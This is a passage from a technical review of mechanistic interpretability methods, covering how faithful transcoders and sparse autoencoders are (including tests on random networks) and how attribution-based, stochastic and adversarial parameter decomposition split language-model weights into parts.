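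They also compared how the two types of transcoder explained Gemma's prediction of "sell" after the MIT software licence phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer transcoders had latents in late layers that responded to lists of present-tense verbs. These latents activated as expected on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls, and steering them negatively changed the prediction to "selling". The CLT's graph had no equivalent latents, so the completion looked like pure memorisation. The researchers don't know how Gemma actually computes the completion, so they can't rule out that the CLT is right and the intermediate step is an artefact of the per-layer transcoders.

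Readers of an online version made several objections. One questioned whether the licence example showed anything more general than a latent missing from one CLT. Another had trained CLTs for Qwen 3 with a separate penalty on the output directions for each layer, which should remove the reduction in penalty for extra directions, and saw little change in how active latents were distributed. This is some evidence against the penalty being the main cause. However, the tanh levels off, so even with separate penalties, extra directions might add little to the penalty on a strongly active latent.

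A third reader cared about unfaithfulness only where it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested giving the toy model numbers other than 1 and −1. A hand-built version of the shortcut shows why this test is useful. Its first latent is ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), and three similar latents cover the other combinations for which the answer is yes. The shortcut agrees with the target on all 16 training inputs, but when a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 1, the target outputs 1 and the shortcut outputs 0.

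### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

Unlike the toy models, real language models have no known mechanism to compare with, but researchers can also test how much a good score means by applying the same method to a model with no learned mechanisms. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training began. Others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix, with or without the original token embeddings.

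As a negative control, the researchers ran the trained models on noise, replacing each token's embedding with a new random vector every time the token appeared. They sampled 100 latents per SAE, had a language model explain each one, and tested whether a judge could use the explanation to tell when tokens in a text were marked correctly. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. Two measures of reconstruction, variance explained and cosine similarity, were often far lower for the noise control than for the other versions, and the random networks' values were generally closer to the trained network's than to the control's.

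Sparse, predictable structure in the activations therefore seems to be enough for a good reconstruction, and the text can supply that structure without any learning. Even in a random network, a word usually starts from the same embedding each time. One latent from an untrained Pythia-6.9B responded to "trainers", and another to "papers". Latents from trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers, while those from random networks still responded to one or a few. The scores did not reflect this difference. CE increase isn't informative here either, because a random network's loss is poor with or without the reconstruction.

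The SAEs may be describing these random networks accurately. Heap and colleagues point out that preserving which word is present is a simple form of computation. They add that SAEs may find much more in a trained model than in a random one, even if the average scores don't show it. In smaller models, the trained version had better interpretability scores, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in a one-layer transformer.

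The similar scores may be partly an artifact of the test. According to a contributor to the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Karvonen and other interpretability researchers accepted the results but thought the automated pipeline partly explained them. One of Heap and colleagues' own checks supports this. SAEs with only four active latents and a dictionary twice the size of the activation were much less accurate at reconstruction than the standard SAEs but scored similarly on interpretability. That weakens the interpretability comparison but not the finding that random networks are easy to reconstruct.

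### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the SAE instead of the target model. They first tested ordinary SAEs on artificial activations with known features: 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active at a time on average. The SAEs had the correct number of latents and the correct L0. When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent pointing in a similar direction (cosine similarity above 0.8). A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features.

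When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and three other designs recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. So a moderately good reconstruction can miss most of what generated the data. The result doesn't show whether an excellent one can too, since more than a quarter of the variance remained unexplained.

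They then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with some components restricted to random values. In one version, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, they could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with those values. A third version froze the encoder's directions, so that chance largely determined which texts activated each latent. For BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents at layer 12 of Gemma, the results were:

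| Version of the SAE | Variance explained | Concept detection with one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The SAE whose decoder stayed near its random initialization did as well as the trained one on RAVEL, the fact-editing test, and its latents were almost as interpretable (0.88 compared with 0.90). Korznikov and colleagues argue that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with a given concept by chance.

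They describe the random baselines as matching the trained SAEs, but this overstates how well the baselines reconstruct. The trained SAE left 15% of the variance unexplained, while the one with a frozen decoder left 43%. The fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 statistical comparisons, but were significantly better in 21 for concept detection and 20 for RAVEL. So variance explained separates trained from random parts more reliably than the tests meant to show whether the parts are meaningful.

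None of these baselines is completely random, either, because each still trains the half of the SAE that isn't frozen. The frozen decoder in the table also drew its random directions from a distribution fitted to real activations, and it explained only 43% of the variance when the directions were spread evenly instead. The 0.8 cosine requirement is also looser than it may seem. A direction can meet it and still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature that was originally at right angles to it, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

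Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces that freedom by about half. Variance explained then fell to 0.691, but the RAVEL score fell only to 0.681 and concept detection only to 0.637. Much of the performance on these two tests therefore doesn't depend on the decoder learning the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general. They didn't test transcoders.

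### Comparing the effects of a change

A perturbation test checks whether a replacement model responds to a change the same way the original does. Researchers switch off or strengthen a part, use the replacement model to predict the effect on later layers, then make the corresponding change in the original and compare the results. If a latent adds (2, 0) to a later activation, the replacement model might predict that removing the latent will lower the first number by 2. If that number falls by only 0.5 in the original and the second number also changes, the two models have different mechanisms on that prompt, even if their outputs were identical before the change.

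This check is especially useful for a local replacement model, because its error terms guarantee a perfect match until something changes. When Ameisen and colleagues ran such tests on their CLTs, the replacement model's predictions were reasonably accurate one layer after the change but less accurate in later layers, as errors accumulated. An attribution graph is therefore better evidence for a direct connection between neighbouring layers than for a long chain of connections. Bushnaq and colleagues cite the same work when they write that activation-based methods haven't yet reached a fully satisfactory level of faithfulness.

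An edit that has the intended effect on the original model shows that a combination of latents can push the model in some direction. To support a claim about mechanism, the decomposition also has to predict the size of the effect and where else it will appear. RAVEL requires only the intended effect, and SAEs with random parts can do well on it, partly because the test trains a mask to choose which latents to change.

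### Does the replacement need the same form?

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a transcoder's architecture makes it harder to recover the original layer's computation. A transcoder is much wider than the layer it replaces and often uses a different nonlinear function, so it can compute things that the original layer couldn't with any weights. Unless researchers already know roughly what form the model's computation takes and choose the replacement's architecture to match, training may find a completely different structure that fits the data.

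For example, a layer with a single neuron that computes ReLU(x) could be replaced by two latents that together compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 2). The outputs match for every x up to 2. Above that, the original keeps rising while the replacement stays at 2, so at x = 5 the original outputs 5 and the replacement outputs 2. The replacement's graph bends twice, which no single ReLU neuron's graph can do. If the training data contains no values above 2, the replacement's squared error is zero, so training on that error doesn't favor the right mechanism.

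Parameter decomposition avoids this because its parts are sets of weights for the original architecture, so the architecture could implement any combination of them. But an explanation can be useful without having the same form as what it explains. The reader who proposed testing the toy CLT on new inputs would accept any circuit that predicts the model's behaviour on them. Olah worries more about unfaithful mechanisms but still expects faithfulness to be a matter of degree.

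Bushnaq and colleagues also accept approximation in their own method. They consider a description "mostly" faithful if it drops only weights that affect the output in extremely rare cases, and they think the gain in brevity is usually worth it. Their attribution graphs aren't complete explanations either, because nobody can compute the model's output from a graph without running the model itself. Staying within the original architecture doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Their imaginary lookup table, for example, explains nothing even though every entry is a valid set of weights for the target model.

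## Splitting the weights and matching the output under random ablation

SAEs and transcoders learn new weights that imitate what the target model does. Parameter decomposition splits up the weights the target model already has. If one of its weights is 5, one part might hold 3 of it and another part 2, and each part usually holds a share of many weights at once. Together the parts have to add up to the target model's weights:

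W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

Papers on the method call this *faithfulness*, but "weight-sum condition" is a clearer name because the property is narrower than mechanistic faithfulness. Braun and colleagues, who introduced the approach in January 2025, point out that parts that sum to the target's weights must reproduce its output when all of them are in use. The reverse isn't true, because different weights can produce the same output. For example, 2 × ReLU(3x) and 3 × ReLU(2x) are equal for every x, even though their weights differ.

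The weight-sum condition is easy to satisfy on its own, for example by making every weight a separate part or cutting the weights into random pieces. The method therefore also looks for a split in which the model needs only a few parts on any one input. Suppose a model stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers. Removing those weights changes the output on a text that uses the fact, but shouldn't matter on other texts.

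This assumes that a network's mechanisms add up in its weights. Braun and colleagues found this approximately true of their toy models and regard it as an open empirical question for real ones.

### Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition

Their first method, *Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (APD), gives each part its own version of every weight matrix it decomposes. A training step works like this:

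1. Run the target model and compute how fast each output changes with each weight. Multiplying these slopes by a part's weights and adding up gives the part's *attribution*, an estimate of how much removing it would change the output.
2. Keep the parts with the largest attributions, an average of k per input across the batch, and add them up to get a reduced set of weights, Wₖ.
3. Run the model again with Wₖ and compare its output with the original.

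The loss has three terms:

L = ‖W − (P₁ + … + Pₙ)‖² + β × distance(output with W, output with Wₖ) + α × complexity of the kept parts

The first enforces the weight-sum condition, and the second trains the kept parts to match the frozen model's output on their own. The third penalises an approximation of their *rank*. A rank-one matrix responds to a single direction in its input and produces output along a single direction. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it.

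Braun and colleagues derive the second and third terms from the number of bits needed to record which parts are active and how strongly. Pieces that always act together therefore belong to the same mechanism, because recording them as one part takes fewer bits. Suppose there are 1,024 parts, so naming one takes 10 bits, and each strength takes 16 bits. Two rank-one pieces that always act together take 52 bits as separate parts but 42 as one part of rank two, because the pair needs only one name.

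For some models, they also matched hidden activations, for the same reason that end-to-end SAEs can have a downstream term. But they didn't want a perfect match, because in theory unused mechanisms add a little noise to the hidden activations. Later nonlinear steps filter out this noise, so a decomposition doesn't need to reproduce it.

### What APD found in toy models

The first test was the toy model of superposition, which stores five features as a pentagon in two dimensions. Its weight matrix has one column per feature, and a column matters only when its feature is present, so the natural decomposition is into the five columns. Standard matrix factorisations can't find all five, since they return at most two pieces for a matrix with two rows. APD did, and its parts had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 to the true columns but were 11% too short. With 40 features in 10 dimensions,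 the cosine similarity was 0.996 and the parts were 6.5% too short.

A harder model computes x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, so every neuron must contribute to several functions. APD learned a part for each function. Braun and colleagues then removed half the parts at random. The error usually stayed small when they kept the parts for the active inputs, but rose sharply when they removed them. Some parts also computed some of a second function, which happened more often when the 50 neurons were spread over two layers.

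Much of this mixing came from the choice of k. Each of the 100 inputs is on 1% of the time, so the average example needs one part. With k at 1, some batches have more active inputs than available parts, so training puts two functions into one part. Raising k to 1.28 almost always provides enough parts, but the spare ones then learn pieces of functions that should each belong to a single part. These problems arise even in a model where the right number is known, and nobody knows how many mechanisms an average token needs in a language model.

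APD was no easier to train in other settings. For the five-feature model, it worked only after the researchers changed how it computed attributions, and that change didn't help elsewhere. For a hand-built network of four functions, they picked the published decomposition from many runs, and it still put some weights in the wrong part. Apollo Research, where they did the work, describes the training as "painfully brittle".

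APD also needs a lot of memory, because each part can be as large as the target model. Splitting the 67-million-weight language model from Bushnaq and colleagues' later work into 10,000 such parts would mean training 670 billion numbers.

Attributions can also be inaccurate, because a slope describes only very small changes. Suppose an attention head scores two positions at 10 and 0, so the softmax gives the first a weight of 0.99995. The slope there is about 0.000045, so the estimated drop in weight from removing a part that supplies the whole score of 10 is about 0.0005. Actually removing the part lowers the weight to 0.5. But this may not have mattered much in the toy models. Apollo Research reports that early tests, mostly on the hand-built network, gave similar results when the researchers removed parts one at a time instead of using attributions.

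### Rank-one parts and random masks

Five months later, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the attributions, the fixed k and the full-size parts. Its method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one *subcomponents*. Each subcomponent has two vectors, v and u. It takes the dot product of v with an activation a, then multiplies u by the result. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, a subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers, while a full-size part takes 2.4 million. The number of subcomponents can exceed the matrix's rank, as superposition requires.

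SPD also learns which subcomponents matter on each input. It uses a *causal importance function*, a tiny neural network attached to each subcomponent, which takes the dot product v · a and outputs a number g from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent has to stay as it is, and if g is 0, removing any amount of it should leave the model's output unchanged.

Training tests these claims by removing random amounts. For each subcomponent it draws a number r uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes an ablation mask:

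m = g + (1 − g)r

It then multiplies the subcomponent by m. If g is 1, the mask is always 1. If g is 0.2 and r is 0.5, the mask is 0.6. If g is 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1. The masked subcomponents add up to a new set of weight matrices, and the model runs with these in place of its own. The full loss is

L = weight-sum error + β₁ × output error, all matrices masked + β₂ × output error, one matrix masked + β₃ × Σ gᵖ

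The output error is the KL divergence for a language model and the squared error for the toy models. Masking every matrix at once makes this error noisy, so the third term masks one matrix at a time, leaves the others whole, and averages the resulting errors in the final output over the matrices.

Without the last term, declaring everything important would be a perfect solution. This term has an advantage over the sparsity penalties used for SAEs. With a squared penalty, an SAE could replace one latent at 1 with two identical ones at 0.5 and halve the penalty. Here, splitting an important subcomponent in two doubles the penalty, because the model's output still depends on both halves and each has an importance of about 1. The penalty also doesn't depend on the size of the weights, so it doesn't push them to shrink.

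Random masks make training more stable, too. APD's output loss sends no gradient to the parts it leaves out, so it can't correct a part that APD wrongly drops. In SPD, even a subcomponent with g = 0 is almost always partly switched on. The derivative of m with respect to g is also well defined, at 1 − r, so the output error can train the importance functions directly.

### Two parts that cancel

Removing all the parts labeled unimportant together and checking the output once can fail to reveal that some of them affect it. Suppose two parts contribute +3 and −3 to an output on some input, and the decomposition labels both unimportant, with g = 0. Removing both leaves the output unchanged because their contributions cancel, but removing only one changes it by 3.

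| Mask on the +3 part | Mask on the −3 part | Change in output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 9 |

APD's losses check only the cases in the first two rows. Braun and colleagues already recognized in the APD paper that this isn't enough. Under their stricter definition, inactive parts must be removable wholly or partly, in any combination. Otherwise a decomposition could consist of invented parts plus one filler part that corrects the weight sum, as in the lookup table described earlier. They couldn't test every combination, so they used attributions as an estimate.

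SPD samples the combinations. With independent masks r₁ and r₂, the output changes by 3(r₁ − r₂). The average of (r₁ − r₂)² is 1/6, so the expected squared error is 9/6 = 1.5, and the two false labels now raise the loss. If both parts have the same importance g, the expected error is 1.5(1 − g)². Bushnaq and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.003 for the five-feature model. With a penalty of 0.003g on each part, the sum of error and penalty is lowest at g = 0.998. Training can also avoid both the error and the penalty by changing the parts so that neither contributes anything on this input.

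If the two parts are in different matrices, masking one matrix at a time exposes them more clearly, because the mask reduces one part while the other stays at full strength and can't cancel the change. The expected squared error is then 3.

The worst masks can give a much larger error than the average. In this example they give an error of 9, six times the average, while half of all random draws give less than 0.8. The gap grows with more parts. If there are 100 pairs of parts, and each pair contributes +0.3 and −0.3, the expected error is again 1.5 because most of the random changes cancel. But masks that keep every positive part and remove every negative one change the output by 30, for a squared error of 900. Random sampling would almost never produce these masks, so a later version of the method searches for damaging ones.

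### What SPD found in toy models

On the models that APD had already decomposed, SPD came closer to the known answer with less tuning. The table compares the parts that SPD and APD learned with the true columns of the weight matrix. A length of 1 means no shrinkage.

| Toy model | APD: cosine | APD: length | SPD: cosine | SPD: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
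| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with an added identity matrix | Failed | Failed | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with an added identity matrix | Failed | Failed | 1.000 | 1.031 |

SPD started with 20 subcomponents for the five-feature matrix. Five became the true columns, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing.

The identity matrix, which passes the two-dimensional vector on unchanged, tests whether the method finds structure that isn't there. A transcoder could give each of the five features its own latent and use only one at a time. SPD found just two subcomponents, which together make up the identity matrix, and both were important on practically every input.

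The decomposition can't copy the transcoder's solution. Five rank-one matrices that each copy one direction of the pentagon add up to 2.5 times the identity, when they should add up to the identity. Scaling them all by 0.4 corrects the sum, but then each copies only 40% of its feature and all five have to be on. Adding a filler matrix equal to −1.5 times the identity would also correct the sum, but the filler would have to count as unimportant, and random masks would keep switching it partly on and spoiling the output. So the weight-sum condition is effective only in combination with the random masks.

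For the model with 100 functions and 50 neurons, SPD split the MLP's input matrix into 100 subcomponents, one per function. It split the output matrix into 50 subcomponents that were active together, which amounts to a single part of rank 50 rather than one part per function. APD had split the same matrix into about 100 parts, and Bushnaq and colleagues think this was because of a badly chosen k. They may be right, but they say they hadn't known which answer to expect, so the output-matrix result doesn't show that SPD recovers a known mechanism.

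SPD also handled a model with 102 functions and 51 neurons spread over three layers, whereas APD had struggled with models deeper than two layers. But the results for the deeper models depended on the random seed. In the two-layer model, the parts' contributions were slightly too large, and the researchers don't know why.

SPD replaces k with the penalty weight β₃, which is easier to set but still affects the results. When β₃ was too low, a single input activated many subcomponents of the input matrix. When it was too high, importances that should have been 1 fell well below 1, the output matrix broke into about 100 pieces, and the output error rose. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest two checks for models whose mechanisms are unknown. The sum of all the subcomponents should perform as well as the target model, and some importances should reach 1 on most inputs.

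### From toy models to language models

In the toy models, the researchers could tell which subcomponents belonged together because they already knew the mechanisms. SPD doesn't provide the separate clustering step needed to group the subcomponents of a mechanism that has a higher rank or spans several matrices. Each of its importance functions also receives only a single number from its own subcomponent, but whether the model needs that subcomponent may depend on other subcomponents or on what later layers do. A subcomponent could therefore stay active when the model doesn't need it.

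For their 2026 language-model decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the learned importances but changed the architecture of the network that predicts them, and the network now gives a separate value for every token position. To enforce the weight-sum condition, they now add a remainder for each matrix, equal to the original matrix minus the sum of its subcomponents, so the total always equals the original matrix exactly.

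Including the remainder makes the weights match by construction, just as error terms make the output match in a local replacement model. An exact weight sum is therefore evidence for a decomposition only if the remainder is small or the model works without it.

### Does the condition leave anything to find?

In an online discussion of SPD, one reader argued that the weight-sum condition defeats the method's purpose. Because a single weight matrix is a linear map, the method can return the directions of the features it handles exactly if those directions are independent. If there are too many features for that, it can only return the whole matrix as one block. The reader's example was the 100-function model, where SPD found the 100 inputs, which have independent directions in a 1,000-dimensional space. The output matrix handles 100 functions with only 50 neurons, and SPD returned it whole.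 The reader also expected mechanisms in superposition to add up to more than the model's weights, since several of them use the same weights.

One of the authors replied that networks also have nonlinear steps, which determine whether a part can be removed. In the five-feature model, when the first feature is on at strength 1, a neighbouring output receives 0.31 through interference. If that output has an offset of −0.35, ReLU turns the negative total into 0, and the output is still 0 when the neighbour's part is removed. Without the ReLU, removing the part would change the output by 0.31, so the part would count as important. SPD can therefore split a matrix into more parts than its rank if something later in the network filters out the interference.

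The author thinks SPD should return a matrix whole if the network uses it as one linear map. Writing 100 separate results back from 50 neurons would be very noisy, so networks probably don't organise their output matrices that way. The author also rejects the claim about the sum. Superposition allows more features than dimensions, but in the existing theory, the mechanisms' weights add up to the model's weights, and there can't be more mechanisms than weights.

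The reply answers the general argument, but the toy models don't establish how many useful subcomponents SPD can find in a matrix. The reader suspected an upper limit, and the author conceded that no model in the paper directly shows SPD exceeding it. SPD never found more subcomponents than the larger dimension of the matrix, such as five for a 2-by-5 matrix or 100 for one with 1,000 inputs, which is consistent with both the reader's account and the author's.

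The reader then proposed a case that would distinguish them, an MLP layer that stores far more word pairs than the residual stream has dimensions. The author first guessed that SPD should find one part for each pair, active only on that pair.

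## Matching the output under the worst ablation

Random masks are a weak test of a decomposition with thousands of parts. If 9,800 subcomponents are unimportant on some token, the average of their random mask values almost always lies between 0.49 and 0.51, so about half of the unneeded weight stays on in nearly every test. Training therefore practically never tests the model with all the unneeded parts removed at once, which is what a researcher does to study the important parts alone.

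When Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions on random masks alone, they found other masks that did far more damage. These masks altered only supposedly unneeded subcomponents, yet the masked model matched the original's predictions worse than chance. Their April 2026 method, *adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD), searches for such masks during training.

### Five loss terms

The loss is

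L = 0.5 × KL under adversarial masks + 0.5 × KL under random masks + 0.0002 × importance penalty + 0.0001 × frequency penalty + 10⁷ × size of the remainders

Both KL terms compare the masked model's predictions with the target's. The random term works much as in SPD, except that each step masks only a random number of the model's 24 matrices, from one to all of them. This covers the cases for which SPD needed a separate run per matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues keep the random term mainly because it stops training from stalling early on. It also stops the decomposition from improving the worst case by making the average case worse.

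The importance penalty sums gᵖ over all subcomponents, where g is a subcomponent's importance and p falls steadily from 2 to 0.4 during training. Starting at p = 2 makes training easier, but an importance of 0.1 then adds only 0.01 to the penalty. At p = 0.4 it adds about 0.4, so by the end the penalty is closer to a count of the subcomponents with nonzero importance.

The remainder that completes each matrix, also called a *delta component*, can have any rank, so it could contain a complicated computation. VPD fixes its importance at zero, so the masks can remove any amount of it. In theory that should keep useful computation out of the remainder, but the KL terms never reach zero in practice, so the last term also penalises the remainder's squared entries. Removing the remainders raises the model's cross-entropy only from 2.71 to 2.72, so the subcomponents account for nearly all of what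 the weights do.

The frequency penalty addresses the case where one rank-one matrix serves two unrelated functions. Such a matrix responds to a single direction in its input, but it can respond positively in one kind of text and negatively in an unrelated kind. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some of their decompositions. In a more extreme case, a toy model from earlier work packs 64 circuits into layers of 21 neurons, and the circuits in each group of eight add up to a single rank-one matrix. The importance penalty does not favor separating them, because only one circuit is active at a time. One subcomponent that is important at 1,000 positions adds 1,000 to the penalty, the same as two that are important at 500 each.

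The extra penalty multiplies each subcomponent's total by a logarithm of that total:

frequency penalty = Σ s × log₂(1 + s)

where s is the subcomponent's gᵖ added up over the batch. (The actual loss divides by the number of positions.) The single subcomponent now costs 1,000 × log₂(1,001), or about 9,970, and the two cost about 8,970 together. Bushnaq and colleagues justify the logarithm by arguing that a part used more often has to be stored more precisely, but they chose it largely by trial and don't claim it is the best option. The penalty would also reward splitting a subcomponent that has only one job, so the masks have to prevent that.

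### Ascent on the masks, descent on the parts

A training step goes like this:

1. Run the frozen target model on 64 texts of 512 tokens each and record its predictions.
2. Feed its activations to the importance network, which gives every subcomponent an importance g at every position.
3. Set each mask to m = g + (1 − g)r, as in SPD, but take r from a stored value instead of a random draw. Run the masked model, compute how the KL divergence changes with each r, and move every r a little in the direction that raises it. If an r leaves the range from 0 to 1, return it to the nearest end.
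4. After two of these updates, compute the full loss. The r values get a third update upwards, while the subcomponents and the importance network move downwards.

The search can't ablate a subcomponent with g = 1. For the pair that contributes +3 and −3, suppose the two r values start at 0.6 and 0.5, where the squared error is 0.09. With a step size of 0.1, the first update moves them to 0.78 and 0.32 and raises the squared error to 1.9. The second moves them to 1 and 0, where the squared error reaches its maximum of 9.

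The r values carry over to the next batch of different texts. Each update moves them by roughly 0.01, so an r needs about 30 training steps to go from 0 to 1, and its value reflects what did damage on many texts in a row. This takes much less compute than starting a new search on every batch, but the decomposition could in principle trap the search at masks that do little harm. To measure robustness, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore start a new search on each batch, with more updates and one set of r values for all its texts.

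The importance network is an eight-layer transformer that takes the inputs to all 24 matrices and, unlike the target model, can use later tokens. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the target has. Such a network could compute the target's prediction by itself and then keep whichever part outputs that answer. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that if training used the importances directly as masks, an almost perfect match would be trivial to achieve and wouldn't show that the decomposition had captured more of the computation. Random and adversarial masks make this shortcut harder because they keep switching the other parts back on.

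### The decomposition of a small language model

The target is the four-layer model with 67 million weights. VPD splits the 28 million weights in its attention and MLP matrices and does not split the embeddings. Training the decomposition took 400,000 steps, or about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of what the target was trained on.

Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, 9,972 ended up in use, meaning their average importance was above one millionth. An average of 205 were active at each position, about 2% of those in use. The last layer had the most active (92), and the second layer had the fewest (19).

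One key-matrix subcomponent in that second layer responds to the word "it". Two other subcomponents, one in the query matrix and one in the key matrix, are important at almost every position. Together they direct several heads' attention to the most recent tokens, and removing the query subcomponent sharply reduces attention to those tokens.

That query matrix has only 15 subcomponents in use. Fifteen rank-one matrices can't add up to a 768-by-768 matrix of full rank, so unless the matrix has unusually low rank, most of its rank must lie in subcomponents that are almost never important or in the remainder. The decomposition therefore labels a good deal of nonzero weight as unneeded, and the adversary can use that weight. The totals also don't settle the dispute over whether the method can find more parts than a matrix's rank, since an average of 416 subcomponents are in use per matrix, well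 below 768.

Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the run with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents to see whether the number in use depends on the number available. All four runs had between 6,500 and 7,000 in use, under a different definition that counts subcomponents active at least once per million tokens. Sparsity and reconstruction also stayed about the same. The transcoders they trained for comparison used nearly every latent they were given, whether that was 4,000 or 32,000.

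The count stays flat because of the masks. Suppose VPD split one subcomponent into ten narrow copies, each performing the whole computation in its own context, and marked only one copy important at a time. The masks could then switch on the other nine, making the output up to ten times too large. A transcoder keeps its inactive latents off, so it avoids this error.

A second check counts the parts of a smaller run that have more than one close match in a larger one. The share was 2.7% between the smallest and largest VPD runs and 57% between a small and a large per-layer transcoder. The low VPD figure is less convincing than it looks, because VPD subcomponents often have no close match at all in another run. Between VPD runs that differed only in the random seed, the best-matching subcomponents had an average cosine similarity of 0.28 when compared as whole matrices and 0.48 when compared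 by output direction alone. The output directions of per-layer transcoders trained on squared error scored 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. That is possible, but a researcher still can't treat the parts from one run as the only correct ones.

### How robust is it?

Bushnaq and colleagues ran fresh searches on 128 texts and measured the KL divergence from the target's predictions:

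| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

At a score of 0.83, the tokens the target model predicts keep about 44% of their original probability, as a geometric mean, and the generated text isn't entirely nonsensical. For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would score about 8. The masks found in 160 or more steps score far worse than that. They make the model give high probability to wrong tokens, even though they remove only parts the decomposition labels unneeded.

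More steps can also make the search finer. Bushnaq and colleagues advise shrinking the step size as the number of steps grows, so that their product stays near 2. The extra steps then let the search tune the masks more precisely without covering more distance.

The adversarial term does help, despite these numbers. Bushnaq and colleagues trained a second decomposition without it but otherwise identical, and compared the cross-entropy of the two at different values of r. The adversarial version did better, especially when r was small, meaning that the masks removed most of each unneeded subcomponent. Training with random masks rarely reaches that region, so one would expect it to fail there. The comparison is useful because people who study a circuit usually work at small r, but it doesn't measure how many more search steps the adversarial version can withstand.

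### How much robustness to demand

If a decomposition isn't robust enough, explanations of single inputs don't combine into an explanation of the model, no matter how many are collected. Suppose the model needs one set of subcomponents for one text and another set for a second text. If the two explanations can be combined, the model should still give the right output on both texts when it keeps both sets. They can't be combined if keeping the second set disrupts the output on the first text.

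Complete robustness would rule out some decompositions that seem right. Bushnaq and colleagues consider a layer with more circuits than neurons, where each inactive circuit adds a little interference. If 10,000 inactive circuits each add or subtract 0.01 at random, together they usually change the output by about 1. But an adversary can remove all the negative ones, and the roughly 5,000 that remain change the output by about 50. To be robust to this, the decomposition would have to label all 10,000 circuits important on every input, although the model isn't really using them.

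Making the adversary use the same mask on many texts mostly solves this problem. The signs of the interference differ from text to text, so the same 5,000 circuits would typically add up to only about 0.7 on a second text. A systematic flaw, such as two parts that always cancel, would still show up on every text.

But this allowance also makes the 320-step result harder to excuse. The test already uses one set of r values for all 128 texts, and an average divergence of 40 is far too large to be explained by interference in a few of them. The test may still be too strict in another way, because it can remove half of a two-subcomponent mechanism, while a researcher who had grouped the two subcomponents would only remove them together. Nobody knows how much difference this makes. Bushnaq and colleagues think substantially better robustness is achievable.

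They don't claim to know how much is enough, but suggest asking which ablations researchers will want to make, and on which texts. For example, someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology will remove the subcomponents that are important in biology texts, and needs the model to behave normally on other texts. That ablation is unlikely to be finely tuned to the interference in some unrelated text. Even if the model goes wrong on a few inputs, the edit may still be good enough.

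This works best for edits chosen by hand, and the one edit the researchers tried gives it modest support. To make the model continue ":" with "o", they rewrote the output direction of a single subcomponent that is important in emoticons, and the probability of "o" rose. Compared with the manual edit, a LoRA adapter trained on 10 examples disturbed nearby tokens less but the rest of the data more, and one trained on 947 examples did better on both. The researchers had also picked a behaviour that seemed to depend on few subcomponents. Because the edit changed only one subcomponent, it didn't test combinations, where the decomposition is weak.

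Combining the explanations of two texts is a harder case. The relevant masks keep every part needed for either text and remove everything else, so they are very different from typical random masks, and an adversary that maximizes damage may not try them. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for this. One of their ideas for future work is to steer the adversary towards sums of the subcomponents that are important on other texts.

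The suggestion also gives little protection when an algorithm chooses the ablation. A program that looks for the smallest set of parts preserving some behaviour may try thousands of masks and keep whichever scores best, so it can exploit the same weaknesses as the adversary without anyone intending it to. Surviving 20 steps of search is weak evidence that a decomposition will hold up in that use.

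### Matching each matrix's own output

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that the final prediction is a poor training signal for a matrix deep inside a large model, because the signal has to pass back through every later layer. They also point out that the weights alone allow many decompositions, and propose using the model's activations to choose between them. Their method, *Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition* (ASPD), trains on the matrix's own output. If x is the input to a matrix W, the prediction is

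ŷ = g₁(v₁ · x)u₁ + g₂(v₂ · x)u₂ + …

and the loss is

L = ‖Wx − ŷ‖² + ‖h − ĥ‖²

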